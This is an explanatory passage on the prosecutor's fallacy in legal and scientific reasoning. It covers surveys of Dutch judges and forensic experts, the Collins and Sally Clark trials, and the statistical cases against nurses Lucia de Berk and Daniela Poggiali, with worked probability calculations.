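Professionals who work with forensic evidence make the mistake too. *Bijkans begrepen* (de Keijser, Elffers and colleagues, 2009) tested 118 Dutch criminal judges, 69 defence lawyers and 99 staff of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, including trainees. Elffers had given statistical evidence against the nurse Lucia de Berk.

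Each participant read two invented forensic reports. In one, an expert compared a suspect's face with a camera image of a street robber. The expert concluded that the findings were much more probable if the two were the same person than if they were different people. This is a likelihood ratio in words, not a probability that the suspect is the robber. The participants then judged whether various statements were correct interpretations of the conclusion. The table gives the share who answered wrongly or said they did not know:

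| Statement about the face comparison | Judges | Defence lawyers | Forensic experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The findings fit much better with the suspect being the person in the image (correct) | 9% | 13% | 1% |
| The suspect is much more likely than not to be the person in the image (prosecutor's fallacy) | 88% | 88% | 63% |
| The probability that it is the suspect is much more than 50% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 71% | 65% | 53% |
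| Others may look similar, so it is very unlikely to be the suspect (defense attorney's fallacy) | 20% | 29% | 12% |

The other report compared tape from a petrol station robbery with a roll from a suspect's home, and its conclusion was weaker. Again, 92% of the judges, 81% of the lawyers and 58% of the experts failed to reject the main version of the prosecutor's fallacy. The defense attorney's fallacy was more common here, with 52% of the defence lawyers and 37% of the judges making it.

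Most participants thought they had understood the reports. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges and lawyers rated their understanding at 5.3 on average, and the experts rated theirs at 6.2. But the judges and lawyers interpreted only about 4.3 of the 7 scored statements correctly on average, and the experts 5.2. Tossing a coin would have given 3.5. Only 19% of the lawyers the researchers approached took part, so the results for lawyers may not be typical.

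A more recent study suggests that legal professionals still struggle to evaluate forensic reports, although it did not measure this mistake. De Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2026), in *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, gave 133 criminal justice professionals one sound report and one unsound one. On average, the participants could not reliably tell which was which.

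### Do true-or-false questions exaggerate the problem?

One objection to these surveys is that people may accept a loosely worded statement without holding the mistaken belief behind it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of some of their items is disputed, partly because people understand "probability" in different ways. A list of only false statements could also mislead people who expect at least one to be true.

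Researchers have tried to deal with the second problem by including a correct answer. When Oakes added the correct interpretation to his list, psychologists still accepted about two false statements on average, and only about 11% chose the correct one. In a 1995 study, Ruma Falk and Charles Greenbaum gave Israeli students the option "None of the statements is correct". Only 13% chose it, even though the researchers had made the students read an article that warned against misinterpreting significance tests.

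In the Dutch study, de Keijser and colleagues asked participants to put each expert's conclusion in their own words before showing them the true-or-false statements. Many transposed the conditional without prompting, and these mistakes outnumbered flawless answers. One participant wrote "It's him," and another wrote that the tape very probably came from the suspect's roll.

The mock jurors, by contrast, had to give a number, and only 13% in the first experiment and 4% in the second gave the figure that the prosecutor's fallacy predicts. These percentages leave out anyone who reasoned fallaciously and then lowered the answer a little to be cautious. They may also include people who reasoned correctly, because a student who began with a 50% probability of guilt and applied Bayes' rule to the hair evidence would also reach the predicted figure of 98%.

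Wrong answers to the true-or-false questions probably come more often from missing the difference between two similar sentences than from a settled method of calculating guilt. At least 79% of the Dutch judges accepted the correct paraphrase of the face comparison but failed to reject the transposed one. The mistake could still matter in court, where a judge may repeat the transposed version in a written judgment. We can't tell from the surveys how often it changes a verdict, which De Keijser and colleagues did not study.

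### Why do people make the mistake?

Experts' ambiguous language is one likely cause of the mistake. Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the problem in psychology to early textbooks such as J. P. Guilford's *Fundamental Statistics in Psychology and Education*, first published in 1942. Guilford used "the probability of extreme deviations from chance" interchangeably with phrases about how probable the null hypothesis was. Dutch forensic experts traditionally wrote that a suspect's shoe had "very probably" left a print, which is a transposed conclusion. Their institute was still replacing this wording when de Keijser and colleagues ran their study, so many judges and lawyers had learned to expect conclusions in that form.

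Teaching may also spread the mistake by presenting significance as proof. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a "null ritual" in which researchers test a hypothesis of no difference, reject it if the p-value is below 5%, and then accept their own hypothesis. Students who learn this procedure have little reason to ask how probable their hypothesis was beforehand. A 2019 study by Cassidy and colleagues, which Lyu and colleagues cite, found that 89% of introductory psychology textbooks that explained statistical significance did so incorrectly. Statistics teachers' own mistakes fit this account but don't prove that students learned theirs in class, since both groups could find the same misreading natural.

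A third explanation is that people want to know whether a hypothesis is true and take the p-value as the answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that all six of Oakes's statements exaggerate what a p-value can establish. They suggest that people accept the statement about the experimental hypothesis more readily than the one about the null hypothesis because they are interested in the experimental hypothesis. Judges and disciplinary committees have a similar interest in guilt, although none of these surveys tested whether that interest causes the mistake.

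Mathematical training does not seem to be enough to prevent the mistake. In a preliminary study of more than 300 students, de Keijser and colleagues found that science students understood forensic conclusions no better than law and criminology students did. Training in how to interpret evidence looked more useful for the forensic experts. In the face comparison, 43% of those who had taken a course on it recognised the main version of the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 7% of those who had not. The share was 61% among the 28 experts who had taken the course and also wrote their own conclusions as likelihood ratios. The experts were not assigned to the course at random, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to attend. Nearly half of the judges and lawyers had attended a course on how experts word their conclusions, but attendance did not help to predict which of them would spot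 the fallacy.

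## Why are the Collins and Sally Clark trials the standard legal examples?

At each of these trials the jury heard a probability so small that it seemed to rule out innocence, and an appeal court later published a detailed explanation of what was wrong with it. The figure was 1 in 12 million at the robbery trial of Malcolm and Janet Collins in California in 1964, and 1 in 73 million at the murder trial of Sally Clark in England in 1999.

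Neither number was strictly a p-value. The Collins figure was an estimate of how rare a description was, like a random match probability. The Clark figure was the estimated probability of one specified event, two cot deaths in the same family. Both figures also came from faulty multiplication, so students may conclude that this was the only mistake. Transposing the conditional would have been wrong even with correct figures.

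### The yellow car and the blonde ponytail

On 18 June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She looked up and saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour, John Bass, saw a woman with a blonde ponytail leave the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a bearded Black man. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, an interracial couple with a yellow car. According to the Supreme Court of California's opinion in *People v. Collins* (1968), Brooks could not identify Janet, and Bass had earlier been unsure whether Malcolm was the driver.

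The prosecutor tried to strengthen the identification with mathematics. He called a college instructor to explain the product rule, which says that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities. The chance of rolling a two with a die is 1/6, for example, so the chance of rolling two in a row is 1/36. The instructor could not say how common yellow cars were, so the prosecutor supplied that figure and five others himself. An encyclopedia entry on *People v. Collins* lists them:

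| Trait | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| White woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| White woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures "conservative estimates" and said that the real chance of another couple matching in every respect was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the state's supreme court reversed his conviction in 1968.

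One fault was that the prosecution had no evidence for any of the six frequencies. The court doubted that anyone could collect such evidence, because nobody could say which cars and people might have been at the scene.

The calculation also treated the traits as independent. If 1 man in 10 has a beard and nearly all bearded men have moustaches, about 1 man in 10 has both, whereas multiplying the separate rates gives 1 in 40. Correcting this overlap alone would change 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3 million.

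Accurate numbers would not have fixed the remaining error. The prosecution wanted the jury to infer that there was only 1 chance in 12 million that the Collinses were innocent. An accurate figure would have measured only how rarely a random couple fits the description, and could not have shown which matching couple had robbed Brooks. The Supreme Court of California added that the robbers might not have fitted the description at all, since the witnesses could have been mistaken or the driver could have worn a false beard.

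### The court's appendix

In an appendix, the court accepted the figure of 1 in 12 million for the sake of argument and calculated how likely it was that a second couple also fitted the description. Let p be the probability that a random couple matches, and N the number of couples who could have been involved. If N is also 12 million, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The probability that no couple matches is (1 − p)ᴺ, or 0.368.
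2. The probability that at least one matches is 1 − 0.368, or 0.632.
3. The probability that exactly one matches is N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is also 0.368.
4. The probability that two or more match is 0.632 − 0.368, or 0.264.
5. If the witnesses were right, at least one matching couple exists. Given that, the probability of another is 0.264 / 0.632, or about 0.42.

The prosecution's figure implied a 42% chance that another couple matched the Collinses. The court compared convicting them on this basis to convicting a man because a witness saw either him or his twin commit the crime.

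The result depends heavily on N, which the court admitted nobody could determine. It argued that N was above several million, partly because one person can belong to many possible couples, and that the probability "soon exceeds" 40% for numbers of that size. In fact the formula needs more than 11 million couples to reach 40%:

| Possible couples | Chance of a second match (court's formula) | Share of matching couples who are guilty |
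|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | 92% |
| 3 million | 12% | 80% |
| 6 million | 23% | 67% |
| 12 million | 42% | 50% |
| 24 million | 69% | 33% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule. If many cities each had 12 million possible couples, and one guilty couple in each city fit the description, then on average one innocent couple per city would fit it too, so half of all matching couples would be guilty. With only 1 million possible couples per city, about one city in 12 would have an innocent match.

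The 42% is also too low. The court assumed only that at least one couple matched, but the witnesses had described a particular couple, the robbers. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, the probability of two heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if we know that the first toss was heads, not just that at least one was. Likewise, if the robbers certainly matched, the chance that at least one other couple did too is 63%.

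None of these figures is the probability that the Collinses were innocent, because they leave out the rest of the evidence. Malcolm ran out the back door when police arrived, and officers found him in a neighbour's closet. The day after the robbery he had paid $35 in traffic fines, about the amount in the stolen purse, and the couple gave different explanations of where the money came from. Bayes' rule would combine this evidence with the match.

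*Collins* shows how a very rare description can still fit more than one couple. It is less useful as a model for hospital cases, because everyone agreed that a robbery had taken place and the only dispute was over who did it. The court objected to the way this prosecutor had used probability, but it did not ban probability from trials and saw "no inherent incompatibility" between law and mathematics.

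### How the Clark jury heard "1 in 73 million"

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost her son Christopher in December 1996, when he was 11 weeks old. A pathologist, Alan Williams, attributed the death to a respiratory infection. Her second son, Harry, died in January 1998 at 8 weeks. Williams concluded that someone had shaken Harry, and then changed his mind about Christopher. Clark stood trial for murdering both boys, and most of the evidence was medical.

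The statistics concerned sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, which is an infant's sudden death that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. A government-funded study had counted 363 such deaths among about 470,000 births. It estimated a lower rate, 1 in 8,543, for families who, like the Clarks, had none of three risk factors: a smoker in the home, no wage earner, and a mother under 27 who already had a child.

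Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, gave evidence for the prosecution. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) quotes his testimony that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 8,543 multiplied by itself, or about 1 in 73 million. He said that with some 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland, two such deaths would happen by chance about once every hundred years. He compared this to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a famous horse race, four years in a row. If each win has a 1-in-80 chance, the probability of four in a row is about 1 in 41 million.

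Meadow also described 1 in 73 million as the chance of the children "dying naturally", although the figure covered only cot deaths, not deaths from an identified disease. The judge warned the jurors that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". They convicted Clark by 10 to 2.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) points out a further flaw in the once-a-century claim. Meadow applied a rate that held only for low-risk families to the number of births in all families. Joyce's *Beyond reasonable doubt* (2002) reports that a British cot death charity heard of one or two double cot deaths every year.

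### Were the two deaths independent?

Squaring 1 in 8,543 is valid only if one cot death in a family doesn't change the next baby's risk. Brothers share genes and a home, so a first death may be a sign that something in the family raises the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of families have a hidden factor that makes cot death 20 times as likely. These families would suffer 29% of first cot deaths, so a first death would raise the probability that a family has the factor from 2% to 29%. The next baby's risk would then be nearly five times the average.

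In October 2001 the Royal Statistical Society (2001) took the unusual step of commenting publicly on the case. It said the figure of 1 in 73 million had "no statistical basis", because nobody had justified the assumption of independence and there were strong reasons to doubt it. It added that the error was likely to be very large and to count against the defendant. Three months later its president wrote to the Lord Chancellor, then the minister responsible for the courts, to ask that only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence. A working group that the Society formed at this time later became its Statistics and the Law Section, according to its *Statistics and the Law*.

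The philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder*, replied that whether the deaths were independent was a medical question, and that several leading researchers had found little or no extra risk for later siblings. Parents who have lost one baby may also take more care with the next, which would lower the risk. He thought the evidence supported at most a fourfold increase, which would change the figure to about 1 in 18 million.

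*Recurrence*, a research review for Australia's Folbigg Inquiry into another mother's convictions, describes two Norwegian studies that found about four and six times the usual risk after a first cot death. Later researchers concluded that most such estimates were too high. Many families who have lost a baby have known risk factors such as smoking, so they are not typical of the population. For a family with none of these factors, the extra risk could be small.

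The Society was right that Meadow needed evidence before he multiplied, but these studies give less support to its claim that the resulting error was very large. The 1 in 8,543 was also uncertain. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, an expert report for Clark's first appeal, the statistician Philip Dawid guessed that the figure might rest on as few as four cot deaths in families like hers. A rate three times higher would have been plausible, and squaring that would give about 1 in 9 million. Taking everything into account, he could not rule out 1 in a million.

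All of these corrected figures would still sound damning to a jury. *How general is the natural frequency effect*, a study of how people understand probabilities, makes this point by allowing for a risk of cot death 4.3 times higher after a first death. Even then, the probability of two cot deaths is only about 0.000006%, so treating the deaths as independent cannot have been the only error.

### Two rare explanations

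The larger error was to consider how improbable two cot deaths were without also considering how improbable two murders were. Dawid showed this by squaring a murder rate in the same way. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2 billion for a double murder, which by the prosecution's reasoning would prove that nobody had murdered the Clark babies. He did not offer this figure as a real estimate. Almost no families lose two babies for any reason, so every explanation starts out very improbable.

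The probability of murder depends on how likely it is compared with the other explanations. Dawid imagined that double cot deaths happened in 1 family in 5 million and double murders in 1 in 15 million. Of the families who lost two babies in one of these ways, three in four would have lost them to cot death, so the probability of murder would be 25%. If the medical signs found on the bodies were five times more probable after murder than after cot death, the odds would become 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%.

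The best-known attempt to replace these invented figures with real ones is by the mathematician Ray Hill, in *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004). His main inputs were:

- **One murder:** England and Wales recorded about 30 killings of infants a year among 650,000 births, or 1 in 21,700.
- **A second murder:** if a parent had killed one baby, the probability of killing the next was 0.78%.
- **A second cot death:** the risk was 5 to 10 times higher after a first one. In earlier work, which Joyce reports, he had put it at 10 to 22 times.

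In the general population, about 1 baby in 1,303 died a cot death, and single cot deaths outnumbered single murders by about 17 to 1. With Hill's other inputs, a double cot death would happen in about 1 family in 170,000 to 340,000 and a double murder in about 1 in 2.8 million, which makes double cot death 8 to 16 times as common. *I was quoting the statistics*, a CAUSEweb article for statistics teachers, gives Hill's own ratio as about 10 to 1.

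Sesardic objected to most of these inputs. Hill had taken the recorded figures at face value, although some parents kill a baby and pass the death off as a cot death. Because recorded cot deaths are so much more common than recorded murders, reclassifying just 10% of them would more than double the number of murders. Hill's figure for second murders came from a study whose participants had volunteered, and guilty parents may have stayed away. Sesardic also thought 0.78% far too low for a baby living with someone who had already killed a child and escaped detection. His alternative figures reverse the result:

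| | Hill | Sesardic |
|---|---|---|
| Single cot deaths for each single murder | 17 | 5.6 |
| Risk of a second cot death, compared with a first | 5 to 10 times | 1 to 4 times |
| Probability of a second murder after an undetected first | 0.78% | 10% |
| More common double event | Cot death, by about 10 to 1 | Murder, by about 6 or 25 to 1 |

Sesardic's ratio is 25 to 1 in favour of murder if cot deaths in a family are independent, and about 6 to 1 if a first death quadruples the risk of a second. Much of the disagreement comes from the probability of a second murder, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Sesardic took his estimate of 10% from Joyce, who had deliberately set it too high to show that the figures favoured Clark even then.

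A study of families in a British support programme for bereaved parents offers a partial check. Robert Carpenter and colleagues judged in 2005 that 80% to 90% of second deaths there were natural. Two critics, Christopher Bacon and Edmund Hey, re-examined the deaths that Carpenter's team had called natural and considered 43% probably natural, 13% probably unnatural and the rest undetermined. Even if every undetermined death had been a killing, killings would make up only about three-fifths of second deaths, a ratio well short of 6 to 1. But these parents had joined the programme voluntarily, and doctors had initially accepted their first baby's death as natural.

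The evidence is too thin for either ratio to settle a criminal case, but it is enough to show that the 1 in 73 million figure was no reason for the jury to assume murder. Both ratios also leave out the medical evidence and compare only two explanations, cot death and murder. Doctors on both sides at Clark's trial largely agreed that Harry's death was not a true cot death. If he died of an infection, neither explanation accounts for his death.

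### Why the court quashed the convictions

The court quashed Clark's convictions in January 2003 because the jury had never heard about laboratory tests that pointed to an infection. Williams had sent samples from Harry's body for testing, and the laboratory found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the normally sterile fluid around the brain and spine. The fluid also contained white blood cells of a kind that suggested Harry had been fighting an infection before he died. Williams knew the results but did not tell the other doctors or the lawyers on either side.

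At the appeal, a pathologist named Morris testified that an overwhelming staphylococcal infection was the most likely cause of death. Other doctors disagreed. The judges had to decide only whether the evidence might reasonably have affected the jury's decision, not who was right. They found that it might have, so the verdict on Harry was unsafe. The case that Christopher had been murdered depended on the case about Harry, so that verdict was unsafe too.

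The statistics were a separate ground of appeal, on which the court heard only brief argument and no evidence. Clark had already complained of the prosecutor's fallacy in her first appeal, in 2000. The judges in that appeal agreed that the figure was "merely a distraction" in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but upheld the convictions because they considered the rest of the evidence overwhelming.

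In 2003 the Court of Appeal was harsher about the statistics. It thought the figure of 1 in 73 million very probably "grossly overstates" how rare such deaths are, and suspected that the horse-racing comparison had a major effect on the jury. It added that if the jury decided one of the deaths was not a cot death, the figure became irrelevant to the other. The court did not decide the appeal on the statistics, but said that if they had been fully argued, they would "in all probability" have been a distinct reason to allow it.

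Many retellings blur the role that statistics played in Clark's case. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* goes straight from the statistical error to her exoneration, and dates her conviction to 1996, the year before Harry was born. Chivers (2024), in *The danger of convicting with statistics*, writes that the cot death rate led to her prosecution, although police arrested her after Williams reported signs of shaking. The case shows well why two rare explanations must be compared, but it is not an example of a court freeing someone because it recognised the prosecutor's fallacy.

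### What happened to Roy Meadow

In July 2005 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct over his statistical evidence and struck him off the medical register. The High Court overturned the decision in February 2006. The council appealed, and in October 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled that regulators can discipline doctors for evidence they give in court, but it did not restore the finding against Meadow.

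Meadow had told the council that he was quoting the statistics, not pretending to be a statistician. The 1 in 73 million was in the report of the cot death study, for which he was writing the preface. But the report also contained warnings that the calculation ignored other factors that might run in families, and that it would be wrong to assume maltreatment whenever a second baby died. The jury received a table from the report without these warnings, and Meadow did not mention them. A defence expert who had helped to edit the report did, and told the jury that squaring the figure for one death was an oversimplification.

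## What happened when nurses were accused on statistical evidence?

Courts have heard real p-values in cases against nurses, unlike the figures that juries heard at the Collins and Clark trials. A Dutch court jailed Lucia de Berk for life after a statistician calculated that chance would produce a record like hers less than once in 342 million times. An Italian court gave Daniela Poggiali the same sentence after two experts said that chance could not explain her patients' high death rate. Later courts acquitted both women. In the United States, a judge acquitted Jane Bolding despite hearing a figure of 1 in 100 trillion. The English jury that first convicted Lucy Letby saw a chart of who was on duty. Her convictions stand while a review commission examines them.

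### Lucia de Berk and 1 in 342 million

De Berk worked at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Her coworkers there had gossiped for months about her tough childhood and striking personality, according to Green and colleagues. When a child in her care died suddenly, the hospital called the death completely unexpected and searched her other shifts for suspicious events. Investigators then did the same at other hospitals where she had worked.

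The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist with a mathematics degree, whether the nurse's presence at so many incidents could be a coincidence. An incident was any occasion when a patient needed resuscitation, whether or not it succeeded. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) prints the numbers he used for the Juliana ward and for two wards of the Red Cross Hospital. Two of its authors had testified for the defence.

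| | Juliana | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 336 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in de Berk's shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The entry of 1 shift on ward 41 was a mistake, and the correct number was 3.

Elffers's null hypothesis was that an incident was equally likely in every shift, whoever was on duty, and that incidents happened independently of one another. He took the number of incidents on each ward as given and asked how often so many would fall in de Berk's shifts if chance alone distributed them. If she worked r of the n shifts and there were k incidents, the probability that exactly x of them fell in her shifts is

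C(r, x) × C(n − r, k − x) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know how common incidents normally are. For the Juliana ward, where all 8 incidents fell in her shifts, the formula reduces to

(142/1,029) × (141/1,028) × … × (135/1,022)

which is about 1 in 9 million.

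Elffers thought that this figure was unfair to de Berk, because he was testing her only because of her many incidents. The ward had 27 nurses, so he multiplied the probability by 27 to allow for the chance that any one of them would have such a record. He then multiplied the results for the three wards together:

| | Probability of at least as many incidents by chance |
|---|---|
| Juliana, after multiplying by 27 | 1 in 335,000 |
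| Red Cross, ward 41 | 1 in 67 |
| Red Cross, ward 42 | 1 in 14 |
| Product of all three | 1 in 315 million |

Elffers's own result was slightly smaller, less than 1 in 342 million. The two results would agree if ward 41 had 366 shifts, so the 336 in the published table may be a misprint. He concluded that chance was not a tenable explanation but added that this did not in itself make de Berk guilty.

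### Why multiplying the p-values was wrong

Elffers's method multiplies the p-values from each ward, so an innocent nurse would look guiltier with every change of ward. A p-value of 0.5 is ordinary, but a nurse who had one on each of 20 wards would end up with 0.5²⁰, or about 1 in a million. Meester and colleagues make this point with 100 wards, for which the product is about 1 in 10³⁰.

The product is the probability of equalling or exceeding de Berk's count on every ward at once. It is too small because it leaves out many other results that are just as extreme. A p-value for her whole record should also count results such as one incident fewer on ward 42 but several more on ward 41. If there are two wards and the p-value on each is 0.5, the product is 0.25, but by chance alone two p-values will have a product of 0.25 or less about 60% of the time.

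The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a correction, which Meester and colleagues mention as one option. If the product of three independent p-values is q, the combined p-value is

q × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln q

For a product of 1 in 342 million, this gives about 1 in 1.6 million. Multiplying had exaggerated the result more than 200 times.

### Using the same data twice

The corrected figure still depends on the Juliana data, and those data were the reason anyone suspected de Berk. Meester and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which John Smith, who lives on the Da Costastraat in Leiden, wins the jackpot. His chance of winning was tiny, the chance that someone on his street would win was a little larger, and the chance that someone in Leiden would win was larger still. Nobody can say which of these chances is the right one for judging whether the lottery was fair, because people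 became interested in the street only after the draw.

Elffers multiplied by 27, the number of nurses he chose to count, but he could have counted every nurse in the hospital or in the Netherlands. If he had multiplied by 100,000, his figure for the Juliana ward would have been about 1 in 90.

Meester and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the Juliana data and testing the suspicion only on the Red Cross wards. De Berk worked 61 of the 675 shifts there and was present at 6 of the 19 incidents. They get a probability of 0.0038 when they treat the two wards as one. (This matches the probability of exactly 6 incidents; for 6 or more, it is about 0.0045.) But incidents were more common on ward 42, where de Berk did nearly all of her Red Cross shifts. Allowing for this raises the p-value to 0.022. Elffers had said that he would reject chance only below 0.001, so neither result meets his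 threshold.

They also simulated 1,000 hospitals, each with 11 innocent nurses who worked 61 shifts. At the Red Cross, de Berk's rate of incidents was 4.65 times that of her colleagues. In about 12% of the simulated hospitals, the nurse with the worst record had a ratio at least that high. The share fell to about 4% when they assumed that incidents were normally more common.

These results are still slightly incriminating, and Meester and colleagues say that the p-value of 0.022 "leaves one uneasy". They also calculate likelihood ratios for the Red Cross data. If the other nurses' incidents represent the normal rate, 6 incidents are about 91 times as probable for a nurse whose average is exactly 6 as for an ordinary nurse. If the normal rate includes de Berk's incidents too, the ratio is 25. If the prior probability of guilt is 1 in 100,000, even a ratio of 91 would leave the probability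 of guilt below 0.1%.

### When innocent nurses differ

All of these calculations assume that innocent nurses face the same risk of incidents in every shift. Meester and colleagues list several reasons to doubt this assumption. More people die at night than during the day, the mix of patients changes over time, and a patient resuscitated in one shift may die in the next. They also learned from informal enquiries in hospitals that people close to death often die while a nurse who puts them at ease is with them. If any of this affected de Berk's shifts, the model could be wrong and produce a very small p-value even if she had harmed no one.

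Differences between innocent nurses make extreme records more common. In the earlier example, a nurse with 2 expected deaths had a p-value of 0.0011 for 8 deaths. Suppose instead that, because of the shifts they work, half of innocent nurses average 1 death and half average 3. The overall average is still 2, but the probability of 8 or more deaths rises to 0.006, more than five times as high. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, find that allowing for such variation also makes the probabilities in de Berk's case considerably larger.

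The estimates therefore range very widely:

| Calculation | Probability of such a record by chance |
|---|---|
| Elffers | 1 in 342 million |
| Elffers's figures, combined by Fisher's method | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Red Cross only, treated as one ward | 1 in 260 |
| Red Cross only, allowing for the two wards' different rates | 1 in 46 |
| Highest estimate that Green and colleagues cite | 1 in 25 |

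None of these is the probability that de Berk was innocent. The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to calculate that during the public debate about the case. He started with a prior of 1 in 100,000 and multiplied the odds by a likelihood ratio for each of four facts:

- De Berk never confessed (1/2).
- Two patients had toxic substances in their blood (50).
- She was present at 14 incidents (7,000).
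- She had written in her diary about giving in to a "compulsion" (5).

De Vos arrived at odds of 8.75 to 1, or about a 90% probability of guilt, which he considered too low for a conviction. Meester and colleagues object that he had no data for most of the numbers he used. The result is sensitive to the prior, since a prior of 1 in a million would have given 47%. But to do the calculation he had to state a prior and weigh the other evidence, neither of which Elffers's figure included.

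### Did the Dutch judges transpose the conditional?

In March 2003, the court in The Hague convicted de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders. The judges first repeated Elffers's result as the probability that a nurse "coincidentally experiences" as many incidents as de Berk did, which could be a fair description of a p-value. They then concluded that it was "extremely improbable that the suspect experienced all incidents mentioned in the indictment coincidentally", and "highly probable" that her presence and the incidents were connected.

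Meester and colleagues call the judgment ambivalent and say it is unclear whether the court committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The word "coincidentally" could belong to the assumption behind the calculation or to the conclusion. The last part is the hardest to defend, because there the judges state how probable an explanation is, which they could not have worked out from a p-value without a prior. Meester and colleagues also object to the word "connection", which readers could easily take to mean that de Berk caused the incidents.

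They are more definite about the appeal, where two of them gave evidence. They write that the judges certainly transposed the conditional during that testimony. The judges also kept asking them for better numbers than Elffers's, but they had none to offer because they thought that no single calculation was the right one. Gill and colleagues criticise this part of the defence, which they say left the court without any p-value to set against 1 in 342 million.

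In June 2004 the appeal court convicted de Berk again, this time of seven murders and three attempted murders. It sentenced her to life imprisonment, with detention in a psychiatric hospital if she ever received a pardon. The judgment did not mention statistics. The judges instead used what people called a chain argument, treating toxicological evidence as proof that de Berk had killed one patient and then requiring much less evidence to find that she had attacked the others.

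The form of this argument is reasonable, because under Bayes' rule, proof that a nurse has murdered one patient greatly raises the prior probability that the nurse murdered another. But every later finding then depends on the first, and Green and colleagues consider the toxicological evidence weak. Gill and colleagues add that the verdict still relied on an intuition that so many incidents were "very improbable", so the court had kept the reasoning behind the number it removed. For many of the deaths, nobody could say how de Berk had killed the patient, and the judges held this against her as a sign of her cunning.

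After further medical evidence emerged, a court retried the case and acquitted de Berk in 2010. Green and colleagues report signs that she was more conscientious than many of her fellow nurses and had quickly qualified for harder tasks. Deaths on her ward rose at about the time of this promotion, when managers had also begun moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to medium care before sending them home.

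### Daniela Poggiali and the "guarantee"

Poggiali worked on a floor for elderly and seriously ill patients at the Umberto I hospital in Lugo, in northern Italy, from April 2012 to April 2014. Prosecutors accused her of killing Rosa Calderoni, aged 78, by injecting her with potassium chloride. Some potassium chloride had gone missing and was found in the wrong place, and colleagues suspected Poggiali of stealing patients' jewellery.

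Two prosecution experts, Franco Tagliaro and Rocco Micciolo, compared her with other nurses. They divided the floor into two zones and counted the deaths in each while a nurse was on duty. Dotto and colleagues, two of whom testified for Poggiali, reproduce the figures for her and for the eight nurses whose hours were closest to hers:

| | Poggiali | Eight other nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on duty | 3,577 | 3,532 to 3,741 |
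| Deaths in the nurse's own zone | 139 | 43 to 70 |
| Deaths in the opposite zone | 52 | 41 to 68 |

The experts wrote that small p-values "exclude a pure chance effect". They described the significance level as a "guarantee" against wrongly concluding that a difference was not random, and said a smaller level gave a stronger guarantee. They also assumed that a difference that was not random had a cause, and that the cause was a serial killer.

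Both false steps from the nurse example appear here. A significance level of 0.001 limits how often a test flags innocent nurses, but it does not limit the probability that a flagged nurse is innocent.

### Mornings, handovers and sicker patients

Dotto and colleagues offer a simple alternative explanation. On a ward like this, most deaths happen in the morning, when the organs of very ill patients start working harder and may fail. Most nurses also work in the morning. The ward's death rate will therefore be higher when a full-time nurse is on duty than when the nurse is away, even if the nurse has done nothing wrong.

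Recording practices can add to the effect. Doctors registered the time they certified a death, not the time the patient died, and registrations peaked at midnight and at 7 a.m., around a change of shift. Poggiali often arrived at 6 a.m. and stayed well past the end of her shift, so she was present for more of these peaks than a nurse who kept to the schedule.

These points are a good objection to any comparison of deaths during Poggiali's hours on duty with deaths during her hours off duty, but they do less to explain the figures in the table. Morning deaths should have affected her count in both zones, yet it was unusual only in her own zone. The other eight nurses worked about as many hours and averaged 61 deaths in their own zones, less than half her total.

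A difference between the patients is a better candidate explanation. Dotto and colleagues note that the comparison is fair only if patients in both zones were equally ill, and nobody had data on how ill they were. The experts also counted a death in Poggiali's zone even if she was working in a different sector, reasoning that a killer could enter a neighbouring one. Dotto and colleagues do not know whether the experts tried several groupings before choosing this one, but suspect they may have.

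Other evidence was less incriminating than it seemed. The prosecution experts pointed out that deaths fell after Poggiali left, but admissions had also fallen because news coverage had made the hospital infamous. The local health authority's medical director testified that the death rate at Lugo did not differ significantly from the rates on similar wards in two nearby towns.

### A regression that seemed to clear her

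Dotto and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to 3,885 admissions to estimate how several factors together affected the odds that a patient died in hospital. The main factors were the patient's age, the sector, how many shifts Poggiali worked in that sector during the patient's stay, and whether a death occurred while she was on duty in the zone.

Contrary to the prosecution's result, each additional shift by Poggiali was associated with about 18% lower odds of death, and her presence at the time of a death had no significant effect. Dotto and colleagues conclude that the increase in deaths was unrelated to her.

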